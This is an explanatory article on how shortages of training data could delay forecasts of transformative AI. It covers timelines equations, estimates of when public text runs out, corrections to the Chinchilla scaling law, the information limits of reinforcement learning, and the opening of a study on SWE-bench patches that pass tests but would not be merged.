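# Data bottlenecks in forecasts of transformative AI

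## What a data bottleneck is and how timelines are modelled

A data bottleneck is a shortage of training data that slows AI progress even when computing power, money and researchers are plentiful. AI systems learn from examples and practice, so they tend to lack skills that few people have recorded and that a machine cannot easily practise. Since about 2020, several groups have built mathematical models to estimate when AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy. The best-known models base their estimates on computing power and the efficiency of the software that uses it. If data for the most valuable skills is scarce, those estimates may be too early.

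### Transformative AI and the milestones before it

AI of that power is usually called "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which an AI technology can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could be a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons,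 that drives such a transition directly.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who came across the definition pictured something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later proposed a threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they reserve the term for AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at least three to five times its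 historical average.

These definitions differ in how broad the AI has to be, which affects what data it needs. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for systems that beat humans in only a few domains, provided the effects are large enough. An AI that transformed materials science would count even if it had no training data on running hotels. His test about the majority of jobs is much more demanding, because the AI must have learned most of what people are paid to do.

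Many forecasts predict a milestone that would come before transformative AI. The AI Futures Model, a detailed forecast of how AI comes to automate its own development, includes one called the automated coder. This is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Such a system would not immediately change hospitals or building sites, but forecasters care about it because it could speed up all later AI research. Forecasting the step from there to transformative AI requires further assumptions, and the step itself requires different data. Code is abundant and a computer can check much of it automatically, which is true of little else in the economy.

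### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values, and most of it happens in two stages.

The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of such predictions, the model has picked up grammar,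 facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict the next token.

Pre-training data is text. Nobody has to label it, because the model learns to predict what comes next and each passage already contains the answer. That made the internet a very cheap but finite source, and researchers have tried to estimate when developers will exhaust it. Developers can also run the same prediction procedure on a smaller, chosen set of demonstrations, such as worked solutions by experts, to teach the model a particular way of doing things.

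Reinforcement learning, the second stage, trains the model by trial and reward instead of imitation. The model attempts a task, which may take thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. A simulated task with an automatic grader is called a reinforcement learning (RL) environment. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, compares these environments to video games, in which a system can play an enormous number of rounds and keep whatever raises its score. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess this way in four hours of training.

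What counts as data is less obvious here. The model generates its own attempts, but developers have to supply the environments, which consist of a task, simulated surroundings and a grader that reliably distinguishes good work from bad. For a programming exercise, the grader can be a set of tests that runs in seconds, but nobody has an equivalent for judging how well someone has run a company over twenty years.

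How much data is enough also depends on the learner. Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, and people are still far more sample-efficient than AI models. Transformer gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars. Recordings that would be ample for a human apprentice may be close to useless for a present-day model, and a better learning algorithm could turn a shortage of data into a surplus without any new recordings.

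### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways data can fall short, a scheme it credits to Herbie Bradley. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how a transition to advanced AI might go.

A shortage of quantity means developers need more of a kind of data they already have, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia or more coding environments of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the existing data covers the right skills but shows them at too low a level. For example, developers may have millions of attempts at school algebra but need careful step-by-step solutions to hard problems by experts. Filtering out the bad attempts would also raise the average quality. A shortage of coverage means the data does not show the skill at all. One of Forethought's examples is a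 dataset of finished Excel financial models with no record of an analyst building one.

The Excel case shows how easy it is to miss a coverage problem. The dataset would look rich if judged by its number of finance documents, yet the files don't record the order of steps or the corrections along the way, which are what teach the work. Estimates of the total stock of text therefore mainly measure quantity. Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage also have different remedies. A developer can often relieve a shortage of quantity by generating more of the same data, and can improve quality by paying experts while they are still better than the model. Improving coverage usually requires someone to record an activity that nobody has recorded, or to build a simulation of it, and that can take a long time if the activity itself is slow.

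### Three periods in which a shortage could bite

The effect of a shortage on a forecast depends on when it occurs. Forethought divides the road from here into three rough periods.

In the first period, developers keep scaling up their systems until AI matches humans at AI research and development (R&D). Forethought prefers to mark the end of this period by parity, the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. It thinks data problems are plausible before then and have already reduced the gains from scaling up pre-training. Code is plentiful, but little data demonstrates research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), went further, telling Transformer that much of what an AI researcher must know is in individual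 people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He does not think better sample efficiency fixes that, because the data does not exist yet.

The second period is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do so faster, and progress accelerates without matching growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes better training methods and better data among the possible sources of improvement. The explosion may never happen. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the feedback accelerates only if a parameter called the returns to software research exceeds 1, and that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. If an explosion does begin, the AIs would be inventing techniques that no human has covered in textbooks,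 tutorials or sample code, which present-day models rely on heavily. Forethought expects this lack of material, together with the difficulty of producing data better than the best humans can supply, to slow the explosion, but would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long as a result.

Broad deployment comes last. AI that excels at AI research will still have to learn thousands of specific jobs, and its developers will at first have little data on most of them. This is almost entirely a problem of coverage. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn most work within a year of an intelligence explosion, while the sceptics Transformer interviewed expect it to take years or decades.

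A delay in the first period postpones everything after it, while a delay in the third postpones only the economic transformation. A forecast that ends when the automated coder arrives therefore doesn't cover delays in the third period.

### The simplest timelines model

A timelines model is a calculation that turns assumptions about the inputs to AI progress into a probability distribution over arrival dates. At the core of many such models is one equation:

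E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

Training compute, C(t), is the amount of computation used to train the leading model at time t. Software efficiency, A(t), is 1 in a base year and rises as methods improve. Their product is effective compute, E(t). Epoch AI explains this with a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve, so that developers reach the same capability with, say, a third of the computation. Using that method with the original amount of compute is equivalent to using the old method with three times as much, so A = 3. The milestone arrives when E(t) reaches a required level, E*.

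If both factors grow at steady rates the arrival time follows directly. Let compute multiply by c each year and software efficiency by a. Then the wait in years is

T = log(E* / E(0)) ÷ log(c × a)

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa for the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives plausible rates: compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year in January 2026. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. If the milestone needed a thousand times today's effective compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, reaching it would take 2.7 years. Epoch AI's best guess for software growth is 10-fold a year, but its 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so the same thousandfold increase could take from 4.2 years at the low end to 1.4 at the high end. Forecasters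 handle this by drawing the uncertain values at random many times and reporting the spread of resulting dates.

The required level is harder to estimate than either growth rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, the most influential of these models, derived it from the computational capacity of the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that this assumes a link between brain-sized compute and general intelligence that nobody has demonstrated. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure but uses a different requirement, and it splits compute into the money invested and the computation each dollar buys.

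Kwa softens the threshold. In his model the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve:

f = σ( v × (log E − log E_half) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so that factor is between about 4 and 67. In his model, research, which uses human labour and compute, also raises software efficiency. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which speeds up research further. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in mid-2032.

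*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length.

Neither the baseline equation nor Kwa's equations, whose inputs are labour and compute, have a term for data. Its contribution is included in A, because Epoch AI defines better software to include better data as well as better algorithms. That contribution may be large. At Epoch AI's rate of 10-fold a year, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but their algorithms look too similar to explain the gap. Epoch AI suspects that better data, along with a few innovations that help more at larger scale, explains much of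 it, but is not sure the numbers add up. A forecaster who extends the past trend in A therefore also assumes that data will keep improving as fast as it has.

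## Estimating when public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate when text will run short. Epoch AI released the first estimate that year, and the researchers rebuilt it with a new method in June 2024. They compare the supply of public, human-written text that is good enough to train on with the demand for it, measured as the number of tokens in the training sets of the largest language models. Demand has grown much faster than people write new text, and the forecast is the year in which it catches up with supply.

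### The raw stock

Nobody has a count of the pages on the web, so the researchers used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated its size from word frequencies. They measured the share of pages containing each of 100 words in RefinedWeb, a large cleaned sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates varied widely across the 100 words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

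An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

With random draws from each range, the median was somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Two other counts give lower and upper bounds for this figure. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. For the upper bound, the researchers estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled that rate to the number of users in every earlier year. This gave a total of 3,100 trillion, much of it on platforms that search engines cannot read. Common Crawl may underrepresent other languages, since English makes up 45% of it but only 20% of the web according to some surveys.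 Correcting for that would raise the estimate by a factor of 2.25 at most.

New writing has little effect on the estimated date. The researchers assume that the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year. Even if it grew by 20% a year, after a decade it would exceed the stock under 10% growth by only about the factor that demand grows in a single year.

### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset better than another if a model performs better after training on a similar amount of it. The RefinedWeb team removed duplicates and filtered out about 30% of its web text, and models trained on the rest outperformed models trained on hand-assembled collections. Another group got its best results by training on about a tenth of the raw text. From these two experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged with 95% confidence that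 developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

Villalobos and colleagues also adjusted for repetition, because a model can learn from the same passage several times, although it learns less each time. The results of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) suggest that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes through the data, so they cut the upper limit to 5.

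The middle of these ranges comes close to the published result:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion effective tokens

The 90% interval for the effective stock of public text runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate includes repeated training on the same text, and the amount of distinct text is nearer 100 trillion tokens.

The 2022 version estimated the stock of good text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that good training data was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and papers. According to Villalobos and colleagues (2024), the estimate rose fivefold after evidence showed that filtered web text could outperform curated text, and another two to five times because models can train on the same text more than once. Together, these changes multiplied the estimated stock by 10 to 25 but delayed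 the projected date by only four years, to 2028.

### The demand and the date

The date moves so little because demand grows exponentially. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. The waiting-time formula for effective compute works here too, with the text stock as the target:

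T = log(300 ÷ 10) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

On this estimate, public text runs out in 2028. It would run out in 2.6 years if the stock were 100 trillion tokens and in 5.3 years if it were 1,000 trillion, so a tenfold difference in the estimated stock changes the date by less than three years.

The researchers doubted that demand could keep growing at this rate, so they made another projection from computing power. It uses a result from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed training budget. A developer can spend it on a larger model or on more text. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and the rule of thumb that came out of their work is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a budget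 of C operations gives C = 6ND. Setting D = 20N yields

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows as chips, electricity and money limit C. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The median training run then uses 5×10^28 operations and about 400 trillion tokens, since the stock will have grown a little.

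"Full use" here means the point at which a single training run uses as many tokens as the whole adjusted stock. The text remains available for later models, but developers can no longer make the next training set larger by adding public human writing. Elon Musk claimed in 2025 that AI had already exhausted human data, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims. Neither claim uses the definition above, and both were early by that measure.

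### Why overtraining brings the date forward

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the model, which rises with the number of parameters. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train a smaller model on more text and accept slightly worse performance for the same training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining, in contrast to older models such as GPT-3, with only one or two tokens per parameter.

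Suppose a developer overtrains a model fivefold, using 100 tokens per parameter instead of the rule's 20. The compute budget fixes the product N × D, so the model has √5 ≈ 2.2 times fewer parameters and needs 2.2 times as much text. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, public text would be fully used about a year sooner, and Villalobos and colleagues move the date from 2028 to 2027. At 100-fold overtraining, the model needs ten times the text, and they put full use in 2025. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the rule. The researchers still based their main forecast on the rule because developers usually overtrain their smaller models most heavily.

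The ratio of training tokens to parameters is harder to interpret for newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its network to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter. Because only the active parameters require computation, such models can train on much more text with the same amount of computation.

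### What more text is worth

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that gives a rough value for additional text. It is the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty on the model's next-token predictions. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their training runs. A shortage of text limits how far B/D^β can fall, however large the model grows.

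The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the Chinchilla scaling law were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the law. A lead author of the original paper confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because of how the team had scaled the errors. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which adds about 13% to the data term at typical dataset sizes. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is optimal, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20.

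For the data term, the original fit has B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849 before rounding, and the re-fit has B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's training set, the calculation is

original: 410.7 ÷ (1.5×10^13)^0.2849 ≈ 0.072

re-fit: 2085.43 ÷ (1.5×10^13)^0.3658 ≈ 0.032

| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 300 trillion tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
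| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

The last row comes from a separate fit on a different body of web text, and it agrees closely with the re-fit. Both imply that going from Llama 3's dataset to the entire effective stock would reduce the loss by about half as much as the original constants implied. Since the loss is a negative logarithm of probability, a reduction of 0.021 means that the model gives the correct next token about 2% more probability on average, compared with 4% under the original constants. A forecaster who uses the original constants will overstate how much running out of text limits AI.

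These numbers are rough. The largest dataset behind the law had 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is a 30-fold extrapolation and 300 trillion a 600-fold one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grow as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. The standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of B is 1,293, more than half the estimate itself. The 20-token rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that it held under three ways of counting the original models' parameters, which differed by up to 15%. That supports the forecast's estimate of how much text models will need more than any particular value for the data term.

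### Training sets since 2024

If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have held about 58 trillion in 2026. Most published sizes are smaller. In Epoch AI's table of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion tokens in September 2024 and its Qwen3 used 36 trillion in April 2025. A year later, DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion, slightly less than Qwen3, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a run of only 12.5 trillion. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, but this is weak evidence of a trend because it is four times the next largest entry and six times the figure for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day.

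Epoch AI's long-run estimate on the same page is that training sets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would have led to full use of public text within three years of 2024. The recent figures don't support that either, but they come mostly from developers who release their models openly. The makers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra never published their dataset sizes, so a much larger training set could exist without anyone outside the company knowing.

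*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct. They went through the code 2.3 times on average, the science and mathematics text 2.1 times and the English web 1.5 times, but used only about 70% as many tokens in other languages as they had collected. They were therefore repeating the kinds of text they most wanted and leaving other text unused, even though their total was far below the 100 trillion distinct tokens in the 2024 estimate. One developer's recipe is weak evidence, but it suggests that the usable share of the web is smaller for a developer with particular skills in mind.

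Limits on legal access may shrink the stock further. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) describes a preprint by Longpre and colleagues on websites that block AI companies' crawlers. In the best and most widely used web sources, the share of tokens behind such blocks rose sharply from less than 3%. The 300 trillion figure does not account for these blocks.

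Demand seems to have fallen behind the projection mainly because developers moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, whereas each earlier GPT release had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed to a shortage of chips, since a pre-training run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 processors for months. Reinforcement learning meanwhile offered similar gains for far less money. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other areas partly with reinforcement learning, then taught a single model to imitate them. The rate at which developers can build environments for such training needs a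 separate estimate.

In You's view, no new pre-training run was likely to reach 10^27 operations before 2027. By the formula above, a run of that size needs only about 58 trillion tokens. If compute then grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend for frontier language models, it reaches 5×10^28 operations in another 2.4 years. Public text would then be fully used in 2029 or 2030, later than the median forecast but well inside the window. Epoch AI does not seem to have redone the estimate. As of November 2026, the recent entries on its *AI scaling* page were about chips, data centres, inference and robots.

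### Private text, images and video

The forecast covers only public text, and people have written far more in private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by dividing a platform's tokens by its share of web traffic. Facebook holds roughly 100 trillion tokens and receives 3.6% of traffic, which gives about 3,000 trillion for all such platforms. The same calculation for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit gives 580, 1,370 and 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which the researchers expect to be right only to within an order of magnitude. For messaging, they multiplied the 100 billion messages sent daily on Meta's apps by 4.5 tokens each to get 165 trillion tokens a year and more than a quadrillion in total. They seem to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round, and the average message is probably nearer 7 tokens, but correcting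 this would not change the total's order of magnitude.

Counting text from platforms and private messages along with the public web could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens. Because demand more than doubles every year, the extra text would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half. The researchers also doubted that developers could use much of the extra text, because the people who wrote it never agreed to that use, most of it is probably lower quality than web pages, and competing companies own it.

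The forecast counts images and video by converting them to text tokens. One estimate put the information in an image at about 3 tokens of text at least, while image-processing software often uses hundreds of tokens per image. The forecast uses a middle value of 30 tokens for each picture or second of video. On that basis the web holds about 300 trillion tokens' worth of images and 1,350 trillion of video, which is not enough to change the forecast much. The video figure may be too high, since people speak at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second, and most of what a language model could learn from a video may be in the speech. However, people can produce new video much faster than new text. If all the camera sensors made in 2020 recorded constantly, they would produce a thousand times the web's existing video in a year. Some developers already train on these sources along with text. Epoch AI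 lists Meta's Llama 4, which has a training set of 30 trillion tokens, as trained on images as well.

### What the date says about capability

A developer who has used all the public text can still train larger models on it, which is called undertraining. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the scaling law's re-fitted constants put the loss about 0.023 above the irreducible error, 0.011 of it from the data term. Adding parameters can remove the rest but cannot reduce the data term. With unlimited text, getting the loss to 0.011 above the irreducible error would take roughly 80 times the compute of the original run. This matches Villalobos and colleagues' finding that undertraining could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling. Getting there would take two to three orders of magnitude more actual compute, which they expected to sustain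 slowing progress for another 3 to 6 years. Counting from 2028, the plateau would come between 2031 and 2034 if nobody found another source of data or a better method.

They did not expect that to happen, because they thought developers would probably get past the shortage with better methods, other kinds of data and text that models generate themselves. Training methods had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, partly by doing more with less data. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%.

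The date when public text will be fully used is therefore a forecast about one input to pre-training. Forecasters can use it to estimate when gains from adding public text will end, and they can use the scaling law to estimate roughly how large those gains will be. They cannot use the date to predict when AI will stop improving at a particular job, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can get slightly better at predicting web pages without getting better at running experiments. Villalobos and colleagues list which data teaches economically important skills, and where that data is missing, among the questions they left out.

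## Estimating how much the data teaches

Signal content is how much a given amount of data teaches a model about the skill its developers want, and it can differ greatly between datasets of equal size. Token counts and the average loss in the scaling law don't measure it, because both give a token from a hasty forum comment the same weight as a token from a proof.

### A record of the work, or writing about it

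Chess game records contain the moves players made and the result of each game, while chess commentary contains opinions about a small share of those moves. A model could learn to predict commentary well enough to write a convincing chess column and still play badly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks that training language models for most tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice. He says Claude can write persuasively about the game without being much good at it.

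Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Public text about closing a funding round or negotiating with an armed group is mostly accounts of the work and advice about it. In *Bits per sample*, an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel points out that even full instructions for a task leave out the thinking that would show a model how to correct its mistakes.

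Text about a task still teaches a model facts, vocabulary and some idea of what a good result looks like. Reed does not estimate how much commentary would teach as much as one recorded game, and the amount must differ from job to job. Forecasters therefore have to use their judgment to decide how much to discount the available text.

### How much a pass-or-fail grade can teach

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of records because the model produces its own attempts, but each attempt may teach it very little. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much, measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one.

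Toby Ord applied this measure to both kinds of training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits for a model that accounts for how common each token is, and to about 3 for a well-trained model that also uses the preceding text. Ord checked the last figure against GPT-4, assuming it has 10^12 parameters and was trained on 10^13 tokens. That many parameters can store about 3×10^13 bits, or 3 bits per training token.

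A pass-or-fail grade has only two outcomes. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, Patel shows that a grade carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

bits. The first term is the share of passes multiplied by the information in a pass, and the second is the same for failures. At a 50% success rate the total is 1 bit, which is the maximum. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries just 0.014 bits because it was so likely. The average is about 0.08 bits.

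| Success rate | Most that one grade can teach, on average (bits) | Most that one correct example can teach (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

The last column is log2(1/p), which *SFT v RL* (2025) gives as the limit on how much a model can learn from a single correct example. On tasks the model nearly always fails, one expert demonstration can teach as much as hundreds of graded attempts.

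The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so the yield per token falls as tasks get longer. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its next version used 23,000. Ord concluded that such training yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that an attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens, about three million times less than pre-training. Collecting 1,000 bits this way would take at least a billion tokens at a 50% success rate and about 12 billion at 1%. If an AI practised on month-long projects, each copy would receive one grade a month.

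### Ways to get more from each attempt

The easiest remedy is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success. The usual training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Developers can include some tasks that are still too hard, since these become learnable as the model improves, and drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Patel similarly attributes the success of self-play in games to opponents of nearly equal strength, which keep the win rate close to 50%.

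More attempts at the same task increase the information per task but do little to raise it per token. According to *SFT v RL*, K graded attempts at a problem with a single right answer carry at most log2(K+1) bits. The grades can only reveal which of the K answers is right, or that none is, so there are K+1 possible outcomes. For 128 attempts the limit is 7 bits, or about 0.05 bits per attempt, and it is lower if several attempts give the same answer.

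Grading each step can yield far more information than grading only the final result. If a task has ten steps and the model independently gets each one right 63% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time, so a final grade carries 0.08 bits. Grading all ten steps separately would yield about 9.5 bits, more than a hundred times as much. This only works if someone can tell which steps are right before the result is known. Patel points to the DeepSeek-R1 team's account of why that has been difficult for language models. Partial credit for the final result is easier to give, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

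Written feedback can carry much more information than a score. At 3 bits per token, a code review of 100 tokens could carry up to 300 bits, although many of them would concern the reviewer's choice of words. A method that learns only from scores cannot use the review, so developers would have to turn it into something the model can learn from, such as a corrected attempt. Patel thinks people learn mostly in this richer way, as when an entrepreneur learns far more from what she saw while running a failed company than from the fact that it failed. He does not know what the equivalent would be for a machine.

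### How efficiently reinforcement learning uses compute

These limits do not show how much a model actually learns, so Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also looked at performance, using benchmark results OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Ord found that developers needed about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, compares this with pre-training. Two earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more inference gives about the same gain as 100 times more pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, Ord estimated that one such step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning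 compute.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The bit count also doesn't explain the poor scaling by itself. If a token of reinforcement learning always taught a ten-thousandth as much as a token of text, developers would start at a disadvantage, but each tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as before. The gains shrink only if the amount learned per token keeps falling, which could happen if developers keep moving to longer tasks.

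Models also improve much faster in practice than the bit count would suggest. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, addresses this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and strong gains sometimes appear after ten. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works worse, even though it draws on every token and so ought to work better. Millidge suggests that most of the bits in a text act as noise because they have no bearing on whether the task succeeds, while the few bits from a grade are all about success. He calls this explanation speculative and bases it on his general experience of training models.

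Millidge still thinks that the shortage of bits limits reinforcement learning, which can improve a skill the model nearly has but could not teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples that resemble the target tasks, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will bring narrower gains than pre-training did. Pre-training on the whole internet improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train. If both are right, a forecaster can expect fast progress on a skill for which developers have good examples and a reliable grader, but cannot assume that the progress will spread to other skills.

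### Grades that are wrong

So far the calculation assumes that a pass means the model did the work well. METR tested this assumption for programming in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, graded by running tests on the model's proposed change, called a patch. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the results for the maintainers' inconsistency.

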